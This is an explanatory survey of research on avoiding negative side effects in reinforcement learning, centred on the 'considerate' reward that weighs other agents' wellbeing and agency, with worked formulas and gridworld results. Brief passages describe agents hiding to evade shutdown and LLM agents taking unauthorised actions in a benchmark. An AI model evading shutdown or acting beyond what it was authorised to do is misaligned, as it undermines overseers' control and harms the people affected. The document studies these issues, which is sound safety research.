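# Considerate Agents: Weighing Others' Wellbeing and Agency as a Form of Pluralistic Alignment

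## Side effects in reinforcement learning before 2021

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries out actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually comes to favour the actions that earn the most reward. A negative side effect is a harmful change that the agent makes because its objective allows it. For example, a robot rewarded only for cleaning the floor may knock over a vase as it works. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, define the term more narrowly, as a side effect that impedes the future wellbeing or agency of others. Their remedy, which they developed in 2021 and 2022, mostly at the University of Toronto, is to reward a learning agent according to how well off and how able to act it leaves others. In November 2024 the same group presented the method as a route to pluralistic alignment, the effort to make AI systems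 serve people who hold different values and perspectives. The method grew out of earlier research that judged an agent's effects mainly by what the agent itself could still do afterwards.

### A robot in a shared kitchen

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues illustrate their setting with university students who share a kitchen. Suppose a robot must make a salad there and leave. Researchers usually model such a situation as a Markov decision process, which has five parts. The states are the possible arrangements of the kitchen, including where the robot stands, what the fridge contains, and whether the fridge door is open. The actions are what the robot can do, such as stepping left or picking up a tomato. Transition probabilities give the chance that an action in one state leads to each possible next state. A reward function assigns a number to each of these steps. The discount factor, γ (gamma),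 is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away is worth about a third of the same reward now.

A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, perhaps with some randomness. The return is the sum of the rewards that the robot collects from some moment on, after discounting. The value function V gives the return that the robot can expect from each state s if it follows its policy:

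V(s) = E[ r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + … ]

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the successive rewards, and E is the average over all chance outcomes. Q(s, a) is the expected return when the robot takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. An optimal policy maximizes the value of every state. A terminal state is one that the robot can never leave and that gives no further reward. In the kitchen example, the robot reaches it when it has finished and left the kitchen.

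Suppose the robot receives a reward of −1 for each step, γ is 1, and making a salad takes at least ten steps. Shutting the fridge door takes one more. The best return is then −10 with the door left open and −11 with it shut, so the optimal policy leaves it open. The food spoils and the next student has no dinner, but this happens after the robot reaches its terminal state, so it doesn't affect the return.

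### Indifference and externalities

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, illustrated side effects with a robot that must move a box across a room with a vase in its path. If the reward covers only the box, the robot will probably knock over the vase. A designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but nobody can list everything else the robot could damage, such as the walls and electrical sockets. They wrote that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment "may implicitly express indifference over other aspects of the environment", and that an agent optimising it may cause major disruption for a tiny gain on its task. They expected side effects to be bad on average, since the present state of an environment may reflect what people want and a disturbance moves it away from that.

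Amodei and colleagues also remarked that side effects are a stand-in for what people care about, which is negative externalities, the costs that an action imposes on others: "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it." Ideally, an agent would understand everyone around it and not harm their interests, but they thought that practical systems with a rich enough model of other people were still a long way off. The Toronto authors later took the remark about externalities as their starting point. Much of the work in between followed another suggestion from the same paper, to penalise the agent for changing its environment.

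### Penalties for lost options

Such a penalty needs a definition of change. The simplest candidate is distance from the initial state, but an agent with that penalty would resist every change, including those that other people make. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, separated the problem into two choices. At each step their agent receives

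task reward − β · d(current state, reference state)

The method measures the agent's effect against the reference state, d measures how far the current state departs from it, and β is a weight. The penalty discourages side effects without forbidding them, so a large reward for an omelette can justify breaking eggs, but saving a few seconds cannot justify breaking a vase.

Earlier methods had set d by whether the agent could get back to the reference state. Under that rule any irreversible act incurs the full penalty, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. Relative reachability avoids this by averaging over every state x that the environment could be in:

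d = average over x of max( R(reference, x) − R(current, x), 0 )

R(s, x) measures how quickly the agent can get from s to x, and is 0 if the agent cannot get there. In one test, the agent has to push a box out of its way. It cannot fully undo a push in either direction, but pushing the box into the corner makes more states unreachable, so that push receives a larger penalty.

The choice of reference state mattered as much. Krakovna and colleagues built a toy restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. If the reference is the starting state, the agent has a reason to take the dish off the belt, because nobody can restore that state once the customer has eaten. They call this interference. Using the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing from the beginning removes interference but leads to another problem, called offsetting. An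 agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from the end of a belt collects the reward and then puts the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. Comparing each action with doing nothing for that one step avoids both problems, as long as the method also accounts for delayed damage.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, put goals in the place of states. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of extra reward functions and penalises any action that changes how well it could pursue them:

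penalty(s, a) = Σ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing) |

The agent's task reward is reduced by a scaled sum over the extra reward functions. Surprisingly, these extra functions could be random. The experiments used thirty by default, and as few as five were enough to steer the agent away from side effects in small test environments. The proposed explanation is that the ability to reach one goal tends to rise and fall with the ability to reach others. Broken factory equipment, for example, interferes with almost anything one might want to do in the factory.

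The penalty covers gains as well as losses so that it also discourages an agent from evading shutdown. An agent that hides because it expects its designers to switch it off becomes better able to pursue nearly every goal, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage hiding. The basic version of the method still failed its developers' off-switch test, because it compares outcomes only one step ahead and gives too little weight to delayed effects. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on the idea by replacing the Q-values with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusting the size of the penalty during operation, with a statistical guarantee on how often bad outcomes occur in the long run.

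### The future task reward

The direct ancestor of the Toronto method came from DeepMind. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, reasoned that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else later in the same place. They therefore added an auxiliary reward, an extra term in the agent's own reward, for keeping later tasks possible:

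r_aux(s) = β · D(s) · Σ F(i) · Vᵢ(s)

Each future task i is to reach a particular goal state, and it pays 1 on arrival and 0 otherwise. F(i) is the probability of that task, which the paper sets equal for every possible goal state. Vᵢ(s) is the value of state s for an agent that pursues task i by the best available policy. In a predictable environment, this value is γ raised to the number of steps needed to reach the goal, so with γ at 0.9 a goal three steps away contributes 0.729 and an unreachable goal contributes nothing. D(s) is 1 in a terminal state and 1 − γ elsewhere, because the paper treats 1 − γ as the chance that the current task ends at that step. The weight β sets the importance of future tasks, and the paper uses the largest value that still lets the agent finish its current task.

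An agent with this reward spares the vase, since a broken vase rules out every task that involves one. It also has a reason to take food away from a person who is about to eat it, since eaten food rules out tasks too. The authors added a reference state to remove that incentive. They take a default policy, such as doing nothing, and run it in imagination from the initial state for as many steps as the agent has taken. The state s′ that results is the reference, and the agent earns credit for a future task only to the extent that the task would also have been achievable from s′. Where every action has a single certain outcome, this comes down to

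Vᵢ(s, s′) = min( Vᵢ(s), Vᵢ(s′) )

If the customer eats the sushi by default, Vᵢ(s′) is 0 for any task that needs the sushi. The minimum is then 0 whatever the agent does, so the agent gains nothing by seizing the dish. The paper proved that in deterministic environments, no policy earns more auxiliary reward than the default one. It left stochastic environments to later work.

In the sushi restaurant, Krakovna and colleagues found that the agent interfered once per episode without the reference state and never with it. Those figures come from exact calculation, which is feasible only in tiny environments. When a neural network estimated the values instead, the agent interfered 0.64 times per episode without the reference state and 0.05 times with it. The network version was also less reliable at avoiding damage. In the hardest puzzle, where the agent collects three coins from among three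 boxes, it still caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent with no auxiliary reward.

No reference state has suited every case. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that doing nothing is a dangerous default for a car on a motorway. They also think an agent should sometimes offset, or undo, its own effects. For example, a robot that opens the front door to go shopping should close it on the way out, in case the wind knocks over a vase. The reference states they reviewed either allow both good and bad offsetting or rule out both.

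### Whose options?

Even with a better reference state, these methods would measure only the acting agent's abilities, because R, Qᵢ and Vᵢ all describe what that agent can do with its own body and actions. Suppose a tall robot puts the only large pot on the highest shelf. The robot can still reach the pot, so it loses almost nothing by any of the three measures. A student who cannot reach the shelf has lost the use of the pot, but the reward does not account for this loss. One of the test environments of Turner and colleagues contains a person who paces across the agent's path and disappears if the agent bumps into them. The penalty discourages the collision only to the extent that the person's absence changes what the agent can achieve.

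An agent that protects only its own future abilities can still benefit other people when their needs resemble its own. For example, a robot that may want eggs tomorrow has a reason to shut the fridge today. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also acknowledge that the general idea of deviation from a reference state is broad enough to include other agents. But they object that every existing concrete measure concerned the agent's own ability to reach states or earn rewards. Their considerate reward uses value functions that may belong to someone else.

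Two earlier proposals had already taken another party into account. One of these, *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019), was loosely inspired by the golden rule. Its agent learns ordinary Q-values for itself. It then imagines a state in which it has swapped places with its neighbour, and uses the value that state would have for itself as an estimate of the neighbour's welfare. The agent chooses actions by a weighted average of the two values, in which the weight on its own value is called "selfishness". At 1 it is an ordinary learner, and at 0 it considers only its estimate of the neighbour's welfare.

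An experiment tested this with a robot and a cat in a small grid, where either could injure the other in a collision. The robot earned a point for each step it stayed in operation. The cat was the only danger and left the grid once injured, so a selfish robot did well by injuring it. Less selfish robots injured the cat less often and learned more slowly, but eventually learned to survive without harming it. The swap relied on custom code and on knowing where the cat was even when it was out of sight.

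The Toronto researchers object that Bussmann and colleagues' method assumes the other party receives at least some of the same rewards as the agent. That assumption is reasonable for a fall from a height, which damages most bodies. It works badly in the kitchen, where a robot that never eats would imagine itself in a student's place and find nothing wrong with an empty fridge. Bussmann and colleagues themselves note that many rewards are specific to one agent or task.

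Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, avoided guessing what the other party wants. Their assistant tries to raise a person's empowerment, a measure of how much someone's actions influence the states that follow. Formally, it is the largest possible mutual information between a sequence of actions A and the state S that results:

empowerment(s) = max I(A; S | s)

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reveals about another. A person's empowerment is the maximum mutual information between their actions and the resulting state, taken over all ways of choosing the actions. When each action has only one possible outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the person can reach. Someone who can reach four states has 2 bits of empowerment, and a robot assistant that opens a door and makes sixteen states reachable raises their empowerment to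 4 bits. The assistant's reward is its original reward plus a weight times the person's empowerment.

Du and colleagues compared an empowerment assistant with a goal-inference assistant, which guesses a person's goal from their movements. A simulated person stood in the middle of a grid with heavy blocks on all four sides, and the assistant could move the blocks. With only two candidate goals, one of them correct, goal inference succeeded every time and the person needed 2.57 steps on average. Its success rate fell to 55 per cent when the true goal was missing from the list, and to 50 per cent when every square was a candidate. The goal-inference assistant sometimes put a block on the square the person wanted, and the person waited beside it indefinitely. The empowerment assistant succeeded in every trial, at 4.8 steps on average.

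Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues doubt that such an abstract measure tracks what people care about, since features of the environment that nobody wants to control could influence it. Amodei and colleagues had earlier given an example of the same weakness, pointing out that a button that cuts the power to a million houses adds only one bit. Helping one person can also leave another with less control. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed a bystander in grids where an assistant served a single user. Depending on the set-up, the assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27 to 96 per cent of the environments they generated.

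### Side effects in language-model agents

The gridworlds are toy environments, but the same problem occurs in agents that run on large language models and do office work. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduced SABENCH, a benchmark of 201 email, calendar and support-ticket tasks. Across 2,211 runs with 11 models, 15.2 per cent included "collateral damage", defined as a change or message that the user had not authorised. Among runs that achieved the user's goal, the share was 12.8 per cent. In one kind of task, the user asks for a reply to a customer about an outage, and an agent that also comments on a linked internal ticket has overstepped. Because SABENCH counts unauthorised actions rather than harm to other people, it would count that comment even if it harmed nobody, but an authorised email could hurt a third person without affecting the score.

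## The considerate reward function of 2021 and 2022

The Toronto group published its method three times in less than a year. The June 2021 preprint, by Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, set out the widest range of variants, including one for agents that act at the same time. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others*, a workshop paper by Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues from later in 2021, reduced the method to one formula with three settings and moved the variants it kept to appendices. The May 2022 conference paper used the same formula and returned those variants to the main text. The scope also narrowed after the preprint, which counted passive processes such as climate and waterways among the "others" an agent should consider. The later papers concerned other agents, especially people.

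### One learner, then everyone else

Only one agent, the robot, learns. In the main version of the method, it acts alone until it reaches a terminal state, and then the others act. They follow fixed policies, so they do not learn from the robot or adapt to it. The robot cannot pay them or tell them what to do. In a short talk, *Epistemic Side Effects*, McIlraith (2023) called this pragmatic because a learning agent cannot compel people to cooperate and people are not always rational. Real life seldom runs in two such stages, as the preprint acknowledges, although a household robot that works while the residents are out comes close.

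The learner's reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′ is

α₁ · r₁(s, a, s′), if s′ is not terminal

α₁ · r₁(s, a, s′) + γ · α₂ · F(s′), if s′ is terminal

Here r₁ is the robot's ordinary reward, such as −1 for each step. F(s′) is a score for how good the final state is for others, which the robot receives once, when it finishes. The discount factor γ multiplies F because the others' rewards begin one step later. The designer chooses the two weights, α₁ and α₂, called caring coefficients. If α₁ is 1 and α₂ is 0, the robot is an ordinary learner that ignores everyone else. If α₁ is 0, its own reward doesn't affect what it learns.

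To calculate F, the designer supplies a finite set of value functions for the others and a probability P(V) for each. The number of value functions need not match the number of people. Two value functions with a probability of one half each could describe two students or two guesses about one student. A single V could also combine the returns of a whole household. V can also account for events between the robot's departure and the next person's arrival, for example if someone usually restocks the fridge overnight.

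### Three ways to score the final state

The 2022 paper gives three definitions of F:

- expected return: Σ P(V) · V(s′)
- worst case: the lowest V(s′) among all V with P(V) above 0
- negative change: Σ P(V) · min( V(s′), V(s₀) ), where s₀ is the initial state

Suppose Ana and Ben are equally likely to use the kitchen next, and V is minus the number of steps each would need to cook dinner. The robot can leave the only large pot in one of three places. The table leaves out the robot's own effort.

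| Place for the pot | V for Ana | V for Ben | Expected return | Worst case | Negative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the robot found it | −6 | −14 | −10 | −14 | **−10** |
| Halfway between them | −9 | −9 | −9 | **−9** | −11.5 |
| Beside Ana's stove | −2 | −15 | **−8.5** | −15 | −10.5 |

Under expected return, the robot puts the pot beside Ana's stove, because she gains more than Ben loses. Under the worst-case score, it puts the pot at the halfway point. The worst-case score ignores probabilities, so a value function with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right can determine the result. The authors suggest using this score to avoid rare disasters.

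Both of these definitions can reward a robot for helping people as well as for not harming them. The negative-change score removes the reward for helping, because increases in a value function don't count. If the pot is moved to the halfway point, Ben takes five fewer steps and Ana takes three more. Ben's gain adds nothing to the score, and Ana's loss lowers it by 1.5, so a gain in one value function cannot offset a loss in another.

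Harm and help can still cancel inside a single value function. If the robot moves the pot to the halfway point and also chops Ana's onions, saving her three steps, her V returns to −6 and the penalty disappears. According to the preprint, the best policy under this score may cause harm and then do "just enough good" to make up for it. The protection therefore depends on how the designer divides up the value functions. If a single V averaged Ana's and Ben's values, moving the pot halfway would raise it from −10 to −9, and Ana's loss would incur no penalty.

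### The initial state as reference

The negative-change score attributes every change between the start and the finish to the robot. This is harmless if only the robot moves things in the kitchen. But if a child is about to eat a cake cooling on the counter, the next student's V will fall when the cake is gone, so the robot has a reason to take the cake away from the child. This is the interference problem from the sushi restaurant. Conversely, if a grocery delivery raises V from −10 to −6 while the robot is working, the robot can ruin the groceries without penalty, because V returns to its starting level.

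Krakovna and colleagues had taken their reference state from a default policy because they reasoned that outcomes the agent did not cause should not count as its side effects. The Toronto researchers chose the initial state for simplicity and left other reference states to future work.

### The future task reward as a special case

The considerate reward includes the simplest form of the future task reward, the one without a reference state, as a special case when γ is 1. At that setting the factor 1 − γ is zero, so the future task reward adds nothing before the terminal state. Writing p(i) for the probability of future task i, the two rewards on finishing are

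future task: r₁ + β · Σ p(i) · Vᵢ(s′)

considerate: α₁ · r₁ + α₂ · Σ P(V) · V(s′)

They are identical if α₁ is 1, α₂ equals β, and the probability of each V is the total probability of the tasks that have V as their value function. In a deterministic environment, the same substitutions turn the negative-change score into the future task reward that uses the initial state as its reference.

The considerate reward is more general because V can belong to anyone, including a person who acts suboptimally. But the match is exact only when γ = 1, and Krakovna and colleagues assume γ is below 1. When γ = 1, any goal the agent is sure to reach eventually counts as 1, whether it is two steps away or two hundred, so the special case loses the original method's sensitivity to distance.

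### Separate weights, skills and simultaneous action

A designer who knows who the others are can give each of them a separate weight. In this version the terminal reward is

α₁ · r₁(s, a, s′) + γ · Σᵢ αᵢ · Σⱼ P(Vᵢⱼ) · Vᵢⱼ(s′)

where Vᵢⱼ is the j-th guess at the value function of agent i. The learner is agent 1 and appears in the sum, so α₁ weights both its present reward and whatever it expects to earn if it comes back later. The preprint also replaces the sum with the return of the worst-off agent, a fairness rule known as maximin. Separate weights make favouritism possible, and Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues warn that someone could set a coefficient so that the agent deliberately reduces another's wellbeing or agency.

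Another version replaces value functions with options. An option is a skill with three parts: an initiation set I of states from which somebody can start it, a policy to follow, and a rule for when to stop. The terminal reward becomes

α₁ · r₁(s, a, s′) + γ · α₂ · Σ P(I) · [1 if s′ is in I, otherwise 0]

P(I) is the probability that the next person will attempt the skill with that initiation set. If all skills are equally likely, the added reward is proportional to the number of skills that people can still start. The coefficient α₂ is described as a budget for the inconvenience the agent will accept. With α₂ at 10, keeping a skill available is worth five steps of the robot's time if the next person will attempt it with probability one half, ignoring the discount. If the designer includes only skills that were available at the start, the reward encourages the robot to preserve abilities rather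 than create them. Weights can also be negative. For instance, a negative weight on a deer's ability to reach and eat garden vegetables would give the agent a reason to build a fence.

This version separates agency from wellbeing more clearly than value functions do, but it doesn't measure how well a skill will go once somebody starts it. Another proposed version therefore multiplies each term by a value V(s′). That formula goes wrong when values are negative, as they are whenever each step has a reward of −1. A skill with a value of −10 would add −10 to the sum if available and 0 if blocked, so the robot would get more reward by blocking it.

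The preprint's simultaneous version covers harm that occurs while the robot is still working. For example, a robot might carry a shared hammer around for its whole shift, long after it has finished using it. At every step the learner receives

α₁ · r₁(s, a, s′) + Σᵢ αᵢ · Σⱼ P(rᵢⱼ) · rᵢⱼ(s, a, s′)

where rᵢⱼ is the j-th guess at the reward function of agent i. The designer now needs probabilities over reward functions instead of value functions. The others still follow fixed policies, which keeps the problem a Markov decision process from the learner's side. If the learner goes on receiving reward until everyone has finished, the formula also covers people who act one after another. The two later papers leave this version out.

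### The incentive never to finish

Because the robot receives F only on finishing, it can avoid a bad score by not finishing. As an illustration, suppose each step costs −1, γ is 0.9, both weights are 1, and the final state has a value of −20 for the next person. Finishing at once gives

−1 + 0.9 × (−20) = −19

Never finishing gives

−1 − 0.9 − 0.81 − … = −1 / (1 − 0.9) = −10

The robot does better by wandering around the kitchen forever. Even if it does finish, it does better by finishing later, since finishing on step n gets −10 − 10 × 0.9ⁿ, which is −13.5 for ten steps and approaches −10 as n grows. With these numbers, finishing is worthwhile only if α₂ · V is above −10. Raising the caring coefficient can therefore make the problem worse. If V is −8, for example, the robot finishes at a weight of 1 but stays in the kitchen at a weight of 2.

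All three papers mention this incentive and give a condition under which it disappears. Their Proposition 1 applies to the expected-return score. If γ is 1, the robot's own reward is negative everywhere, and some policy reaches a terminal state with probability 1 from any starting point, then every optimal policy for the considerate reward also reaches a terminal state with probability 1.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an optimal policy does not always terminate. Then there is a state from which the robot has some chance of continuing forever. Without discounting, an endless series of negative rewards adds up to minus infinity, so the value of that state is minus infinity. A terminating policy gives every state a finite value, so the first policy was not optimal. In the example above, when γ is set to 1, the return is −21 for finishing at once and minus infinity for never finishing.

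The argument also needs α₁ to be above 0, which the proposition does not state. At α₁ = 0 the steps carry no penalty, so a robot that never finishes gets 0, which is better than −20. The proposition does not cover discounted problems (the 2021 experiments used γ = 1) or tasks with positive rewards along the way, and the 2022 paper still lists the incentive not to finish as a limitation. Another possible remedy comes from the future task reward, which gives part of its auxiliary term at every step. If V stayed at −20 throughout, that rule would give −30 for never finishing and −21 for finishing at once.

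### Protecting others' goals in planning

Members of the group developed the same idea for symbolic planning, in which a program has an explicit model of what each action does and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. In the 2022 conference paper *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues describe each state as a list of facts and distinguish side effects by what they change. A fluent side effect is any change to a fact that the goal did not require. A goal side effect occurs when the plan makes a goal unreachable for another agent who could have reached it before. A policy side effect occurs when the plan prevents another agent's usual way of reaching a goal from working, even if a different way still works.

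Their example is a robot truck that drives to a factory and leaves oil on every square it touches. Animals cannot enter oily squares. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash in a fountain. The direct route blocks all three goals. The truck can also clean up to three squares, and a well-chosen plan lets the beaver reach the tree and the raccoon reach the fountain, though the raccoon must take a detour. This plan has one goal side effect, because the beaver cannot reach the wood, and two policy side effects.

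To find such a plan, the program minimises the total weight of the goals that others can no longer reach. If each weight is the probability that the next agent to act will have that goal, the best plan maximises the chance that this agent can still succeed. The calculation is close to the options reward, but it uses the set of states from which an agent can reach its goal instead of the initiation set of a skill. Minimising the number of changed facts is a poor substitute. In the truck example, it reduced the changes from 17 to 13, but the plan still blocked all three animal goals.

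Planning requires a description detailed enough to represent the harm, such as a fact that records whether a vase is broken. The method also considers only the next goal someone pursues, not a series of goals. A robot protecting a chosen set of goals might disrupt the environment more than it otherwise would, and so block goals outside the set.

### Changes to what others know

People can lose agency even when every object they need is within reach. If a robot moves the plates to another cupboard, a student who doesn't know this may search the kitchen or give up. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) defines an epistemic side effect as a change to someone's knowledge or beliefs that the agent's objective did not specify. The result can be a false belief, like the student's about the plates, or ignorance, as when someone's password is changed without notice.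 A true belief can also do harm. In one example, a virtual assistant correctly tells Bob that the mall is open during a pandemic, and he goes there and catches the disease. McIlraith argues that such effects may be more dangerous than physical ones, because people can see and respond to a broken vase but can't inspect one another's beliefs.

The original reward cannot represent these effects, because V(s′) depends only on the state of the kitchen. What a student does next also depends on what the student has seen. Klassen and colleagues therefore use a value function with two inputs, V(h, s′), where h is the history of the student's observations. The terminal reward becomes

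α₁ · r(s, a, s′) + γ · α₂ · E[ V(h, s′) ]

where E is the average over the possible value functions. In one test kitchen, a robot takes utensils from one cupboard and dishes from another, and the quickest way to finish is to put everything in a single cupboard. With the new reward, it takes extra steps to return each item to where the person expects it. In another, the floor is wet and the shortest path would knock over the warning sign. The floor is equally slippery with or without the sign, but the person's expected return is lower without it, so the robot walks around.

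The paper also adapts the negative-change score, but averages V over all the possibilities before taking the lower of the final and initial averages. A gain under one guess about the person can therefore offset a loss under another, which the 2022 formula prevents.

This reward accounts for beliefs only through their effect on returns. A false belief that never lowers the person's returns is not penalized, although the reward's designers think such a belief may be bad in itself. The reward is also poorly suited to tasks whose goal is knowledge, such as finding out where an object is.

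### Where the value functions come from

Every version of the method needs information about what is good for other people, and none of the three original papers attempts to obtain it. In most of the 2021 experiments, the researchers trained the other agents first and gave the learner their value functions, so it had accurate information about those it was supposed to consider. For real settings, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues suggest in the preprint that designers could watch the environment over time, run simulations or use crowdsourcing, but they don't develop any of these ideas.

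An error in P(V) can cause harm as well as weaken the protection. A robot that wrongly expects a student to cook fish tonight may take the fish out of the freezer, and it will spoil by morning. An ordinary robot that ignored everyone would have left the fish alone. The workshop paper warns that an agent with the wrong distribution might cause more harm "in a misguided effort to help others". The negative-change score removes the reward for such help, but it relies on the same value functions to recognise harm. As a safeguard, the preprint proposes testing the finished policy in simulations with varied environments, much as engineers test safety-critical software, though it notes that this is not foolproof.

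In 2022, Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith proposed a more definite procedure in *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)*. The robot would simulate the person by sampling possible reward functions, using reinforcement learning to find a policy for each, and estimating the value functions of those policies. The problem then becomes how to choose the reward functions. The procedure also assumes that the robot knows what the person can observe and that the two have equivalent actions available, so it doesn't cover the tall robot and the short student.

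The 2023 version of that paper drops the procedure and calls the source of the distribution "an important challenge". It suggests inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's reward function from their behaviour. According to the paper, the robot needs only the average of the value functions, not the whole distribution. That makes the task easier for the expected-return score, but the worst-case score and the 2022 negative-change score still require the separate value functions.

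## Experiments with agents that count others

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested the considerate reward in gridworlds, small maps on which an agent moves one square at a time and every action has one certain outcome. The agents learned by Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated Q-values, one for each action in each state, and corrects them by trial and error. In most of the tests, the acting agent was given the others' value functions, and it was usually certain which one applied. Both γ and the weight on the acting agent's own reward, α₁, were 1, so only the caring coefficient for others, α₂, varied. The problems were very small, and in several tests training took less than a minute.

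### Four kitchens

In the kitchen tests, a robot prepares a meal and leaves, then a second agent comes in to cook. Each action reduces the reward by 1. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues compared three rewards. The ordinary reward covers only the robot's own meal. The second follows the future task method of Krakovna and colleagues and adds the value of the next agent's task as if the robot were going to do it. The considerate reward uses the next agent's own value function, with the expected-return score and both coefficients set to 1.

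The table gives the extra steps for the robot and then for the next agent, compared with what each would need if it started from the initial kitchen and ignored everyone else.

| Reward | Salad | Peanut | Salt | Cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0, impossible | 0, impossible | 0, impossible | 0, 0 |
| Future task | 1, 0 | 1, impossible | 1, 1 | 1, −2 |
| Considerate | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, −2 |

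Salad is the case of the open fridge, and both added rewards lead the robot to shut the door.

In Peanut, the robot's cooking contaminates the kitchen. Cleaning takes one step and is enough for a cook without allergies, but the next cook has an allergy and needs the kitchen disinfected, which takes two steps. The future task robot has no allergy, so its own value function rates a clean kitchen as highly as a disinfected one, and a second step would only add a penalty of 1. It therefore stops after cleaning, and the next cook still cannot use the kitchen. The considerate robot counts the allergic cook's value function, which is very low for a kitchen that is only clean, so it takes the second step.

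In Salt, either added reward makes the robot return the salt shaker to the shelves, but a tall robot that imagines itself as the next cook may choose the top shelf, which means one more step for a shorter cook. In Cookies, the robot doesn't need the oven but turns it on for the next cook, which takes the robot one step and saves the next cook two. This is worthwhile only if 2α₂ is more than 1, so the robot would leave the oven off if the coefficient α₂ were below one half.

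The future task robot in this comparison lacked the reference state that Krakovna and colleagues used to prevent interference, so it wasn't their full method. The considerate robot also had more information, because the value function it received already reflected the allergy.

### One key, two workers

The clearest numbers come from Craft-World, a grid loosely based on the game Minecraft. Two agents start in the top left corner, and each has to make a box and leave. Making a box requires wood, a hammer and access to a factory, and the only key to the factory can be stored in two places. In the version in Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues' preprint, both agents move at the same time. The second follows a fixed routine. It takes the key if it is available, then collects the hammer and the wood. If it still needs the key, it waits at the storage place near the exit until the key is returned.

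The acting agent learned one of three policies, depending on α₂.

| Policy of the acting agent | Its return | Second agent's return | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Use the key first, then return it | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Let the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The −123 includes a penalty of 100, because the second agent can't finish its box without the key.

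The agent maximises its own return plus α₂ times the second agent's, so the three policies score

leave with the key: −24 − 123·α₂

return it: −25 − 33·α₂

go second: −33 − 25·α₂

The first two scores are equal when 90·α₂ = 1, which gives α₂ = 1/90, or about 0.011. Below that value the agent leaves with the key, and above it the agent takes one more step to put it back. The second and third scores are equal when 8·α₂ = 8, so above α₂ = 1 the agent waits its turn. Each switching point is the number of extra steps the acting agent takes divided by the number of points the other agent gains, which is 1/90 for the first and 8/8 for the second.

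Any coefficient between 0.011 and 1 therefore produces the same behaviour, so returning the key does not depend on careful tuning. However, the switching points depend on the units of reward. If the second agent's rewards were all ten times larger, both points would fall to a tenth of their values, although nothing in the factory would have changed. The researchers acknowledge that different agents' rewards may be on very different scales and that coefficients to correct for this may be hard to find.

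### When more caring lowers the total

In the other version of Craft-World, the second agent arrives after the first has left. The first agent has more ways to help in this version. It can leave the key near the door where the second agent will come in, and it can carry a spare hammer and spare wood to the factory. Leaving spare wood carries an extra penalty of 12. The researchers trained the agent 700 times, raising α₂ from 0 to 7 in steps of 0.01.

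When the weight on the other agent was 0, the agent left with the key. At small positive weights it returned the key on its way out, which reduced its own reward little or not at all and helped the second agent a lot. At high weights it carried the extra materials, and the average return of the two agents fell. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues concluded that too much caring does not maximize the collective reward.

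This follows from the reward. When α₂ is 1, the agent maximises the sum of the two returns, so no other coefficient can produce a higher sum. Above 1, it accepts trades in which it loses more than the other agent gains. Suppose the spare wood saves the second agent six steps. The first agent's return falls by 12 and the second's rises by 6, so the sum drops by 6, but the first agent will still make the trade at any coefficient above 2. In the simultaneous version, the total stayed at −58 above the second switching point only because waiting happened to save one agent as many steps as it added for the other.

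The preprint also reports that as the coefficient rose, the acting agent's own return never increased and the other's never decreased. For a weighted sum of two returns, this must be so. Let policy A be the best at coefficient α and policy B the best at a larger coefficient β, with r for the agent's own return and V for the other's:

r(A) + α·V(A) ≥ r(B) + α·V(B)

r(B) + β·V(B) ≥ r(A) + β·V(A)

Adding the two lines gives (β − α)·(V(B) − V(A)) ≥ 0, so the other agent does at least as well under B as under A. The first line implies that the acting agent does no better under B than under A. So if the value function is correct and the agent finds the best policy, raising the coefficient never lowers the other agent's return or raises the acting agent's own.

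### A garden and a doll

With more than two agents, a large coefficient for one can leave another worse off. In one test, three agents walk separately from the same corner to an exit, and each loses 1 per step. The shortest path crosses a garden that belongs to the second agent, who loses 20 whenever somebody walks through it. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024) reuse this test in *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* and call the owner Alice and the third agent Bob. The acting agent's coefficients for itself and Bob are both 1.

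With a coefficient of 0 for Alice, the acting agent tramples the flowers. At 1 it walks around them, because the penalty for the detour is less than the 20 Alice loses if they are trampled. At 10 it also builds a fence, which carries a penalty of 50 and forces Bob to take the long way round. Keeping Bob off the flowers spares Alice a loss of 20. The acting agent values this at 20 when the coefficient is 1, which is too little to justify the fence, and at 200 when the coefficient is 10. Bob's extra steps also count against the fence, at a weight of 1, but there are far too few of them to prevent it.

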